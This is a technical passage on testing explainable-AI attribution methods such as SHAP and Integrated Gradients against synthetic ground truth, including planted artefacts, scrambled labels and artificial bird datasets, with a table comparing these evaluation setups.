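*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) shows more clearly how the truth about the data can differ from the truth about the model. In one of its three synthetic tables, five columns determine the label, apart from some random error, and the other fifteen are noise. SHAP put 16% of its score on the noise columns, Integrated Gradients put 25%, and Katakam's method put 7%. Katakam's method filters out gradient directions that are rare in the training data. In a table with interacting columns, all methods put at least 40% on noise.

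Katakam calculated the correct scores from the rule that generated the labels, not from the trained network. On the two harder tables, the network fitted 100% of its training labels, including those that random error had changed. It may well have used the noise columns to memorise the changed labels. If so, a score on those columns could be faithful, and a method that filters it out would look better while describing the network less accurately.

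Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, make this distinction explicit and choose the truth about the model. They build on a collection of artificial birds with separate parts, such as wings and a beak. To find out how important the wings are, they remove them and record the change in the model's output:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

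The original collection's training data includes birds with missing parts, so such images are not outside the model's training distribution. The model doesn't have to follow the intended rule, or even be accurate, because the tester measures whatever rule it has learned. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues apply this to bird silhouettes, the silhouettes' outlines converted to sequences of numbers, and a three-column table.

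A perfect overlap score is 1. Integrated Gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT, tied for the best score on silhouettes, with 0.38. The standard deviation was 0.43, so small differences between methods mean little. RISE did best on sequences with 0.52, while Kernel SHAP got 0.007. On the table, the plain gradient got 0.98 and Integrated Gradients got 0.64.

The gradient was almost guaranteed to succeed on the table, because Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a column's importance as the change in output when its value drops by one of 100 small steps, which is very nearly the slope. Integrated Gradients measures the change over the whole distance from zero, so it was bound to lose wherever that differs from the slope. The silhouette test also depends on how importance is defined. Like other tests that remove one part at a time, it misses parts that can substitute for each other.

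### Comparing the guarantees

| Case | What is known | How it is known | What remains assumed | Distance from natural data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and birds on fixed backgrounds | The background is enough for the right answer | Accuracy on empty backgrounds | That the animal doesn't matter, which proved unsafe | Real photographs in artificial combinations |
| Scrambled labels | The model uses the joint effective region | Accuracy above the ceiling | That it ignores everything else | Real photographs or reviews with meaningless labels |
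| Planted names | The names affect the model's answers | Swapping names in the same reviews | That the name matters in a particular review | Real reviews with a few altered words |
| DiFull | Three of four photographs have no effect | Missing connections | Which parts of the connected photograph matter | Real photographs, altered network |
| SMERF | Which objects decide the label | Accuracy on every combination | That other objects never move the score | Simple drawings |
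| AttributionLab | The entire computation | Hand-set weights | That trained networks behave similarly | Coloured patches, artificial network |
| "Where's Waldo?" shapes | The model uses the shape | High accuracy on shared backgrounds | That the background has no effect | Drawn shapes on busy illustrations |
| Bird parts | The effect of removing each part | Measurement on the trained model | That removing one part at a time is the right definition | Artificial birds and silhouettes |

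The more a tester knows about a model, the less it usually resembles the models people use. Scrambled labels are a good compromise for images and text, because the model trains normally and the tester needs only its accuracy to confirm that it uses the feature. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before developers explain a real model, they use scrambled labels to train one that must use a known artefact, and see whether their chosen method finds it.

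A dry run is easier than real debugging in that the developers know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that attribution methods often reveal artefacts that people already suspect but seem less effective at revealing unexpected ones. In the 2020 study of 54 people by Adebayo and colleagues, participants who saw Integrated Gradients maps gave the same median rating, 3 out of 5, to a normal model and one trained on misleading backgrounds. Developers could make the dry run more realistic by having one person plant the artefact and another, who doesn't know what it is, look for it in the maps.
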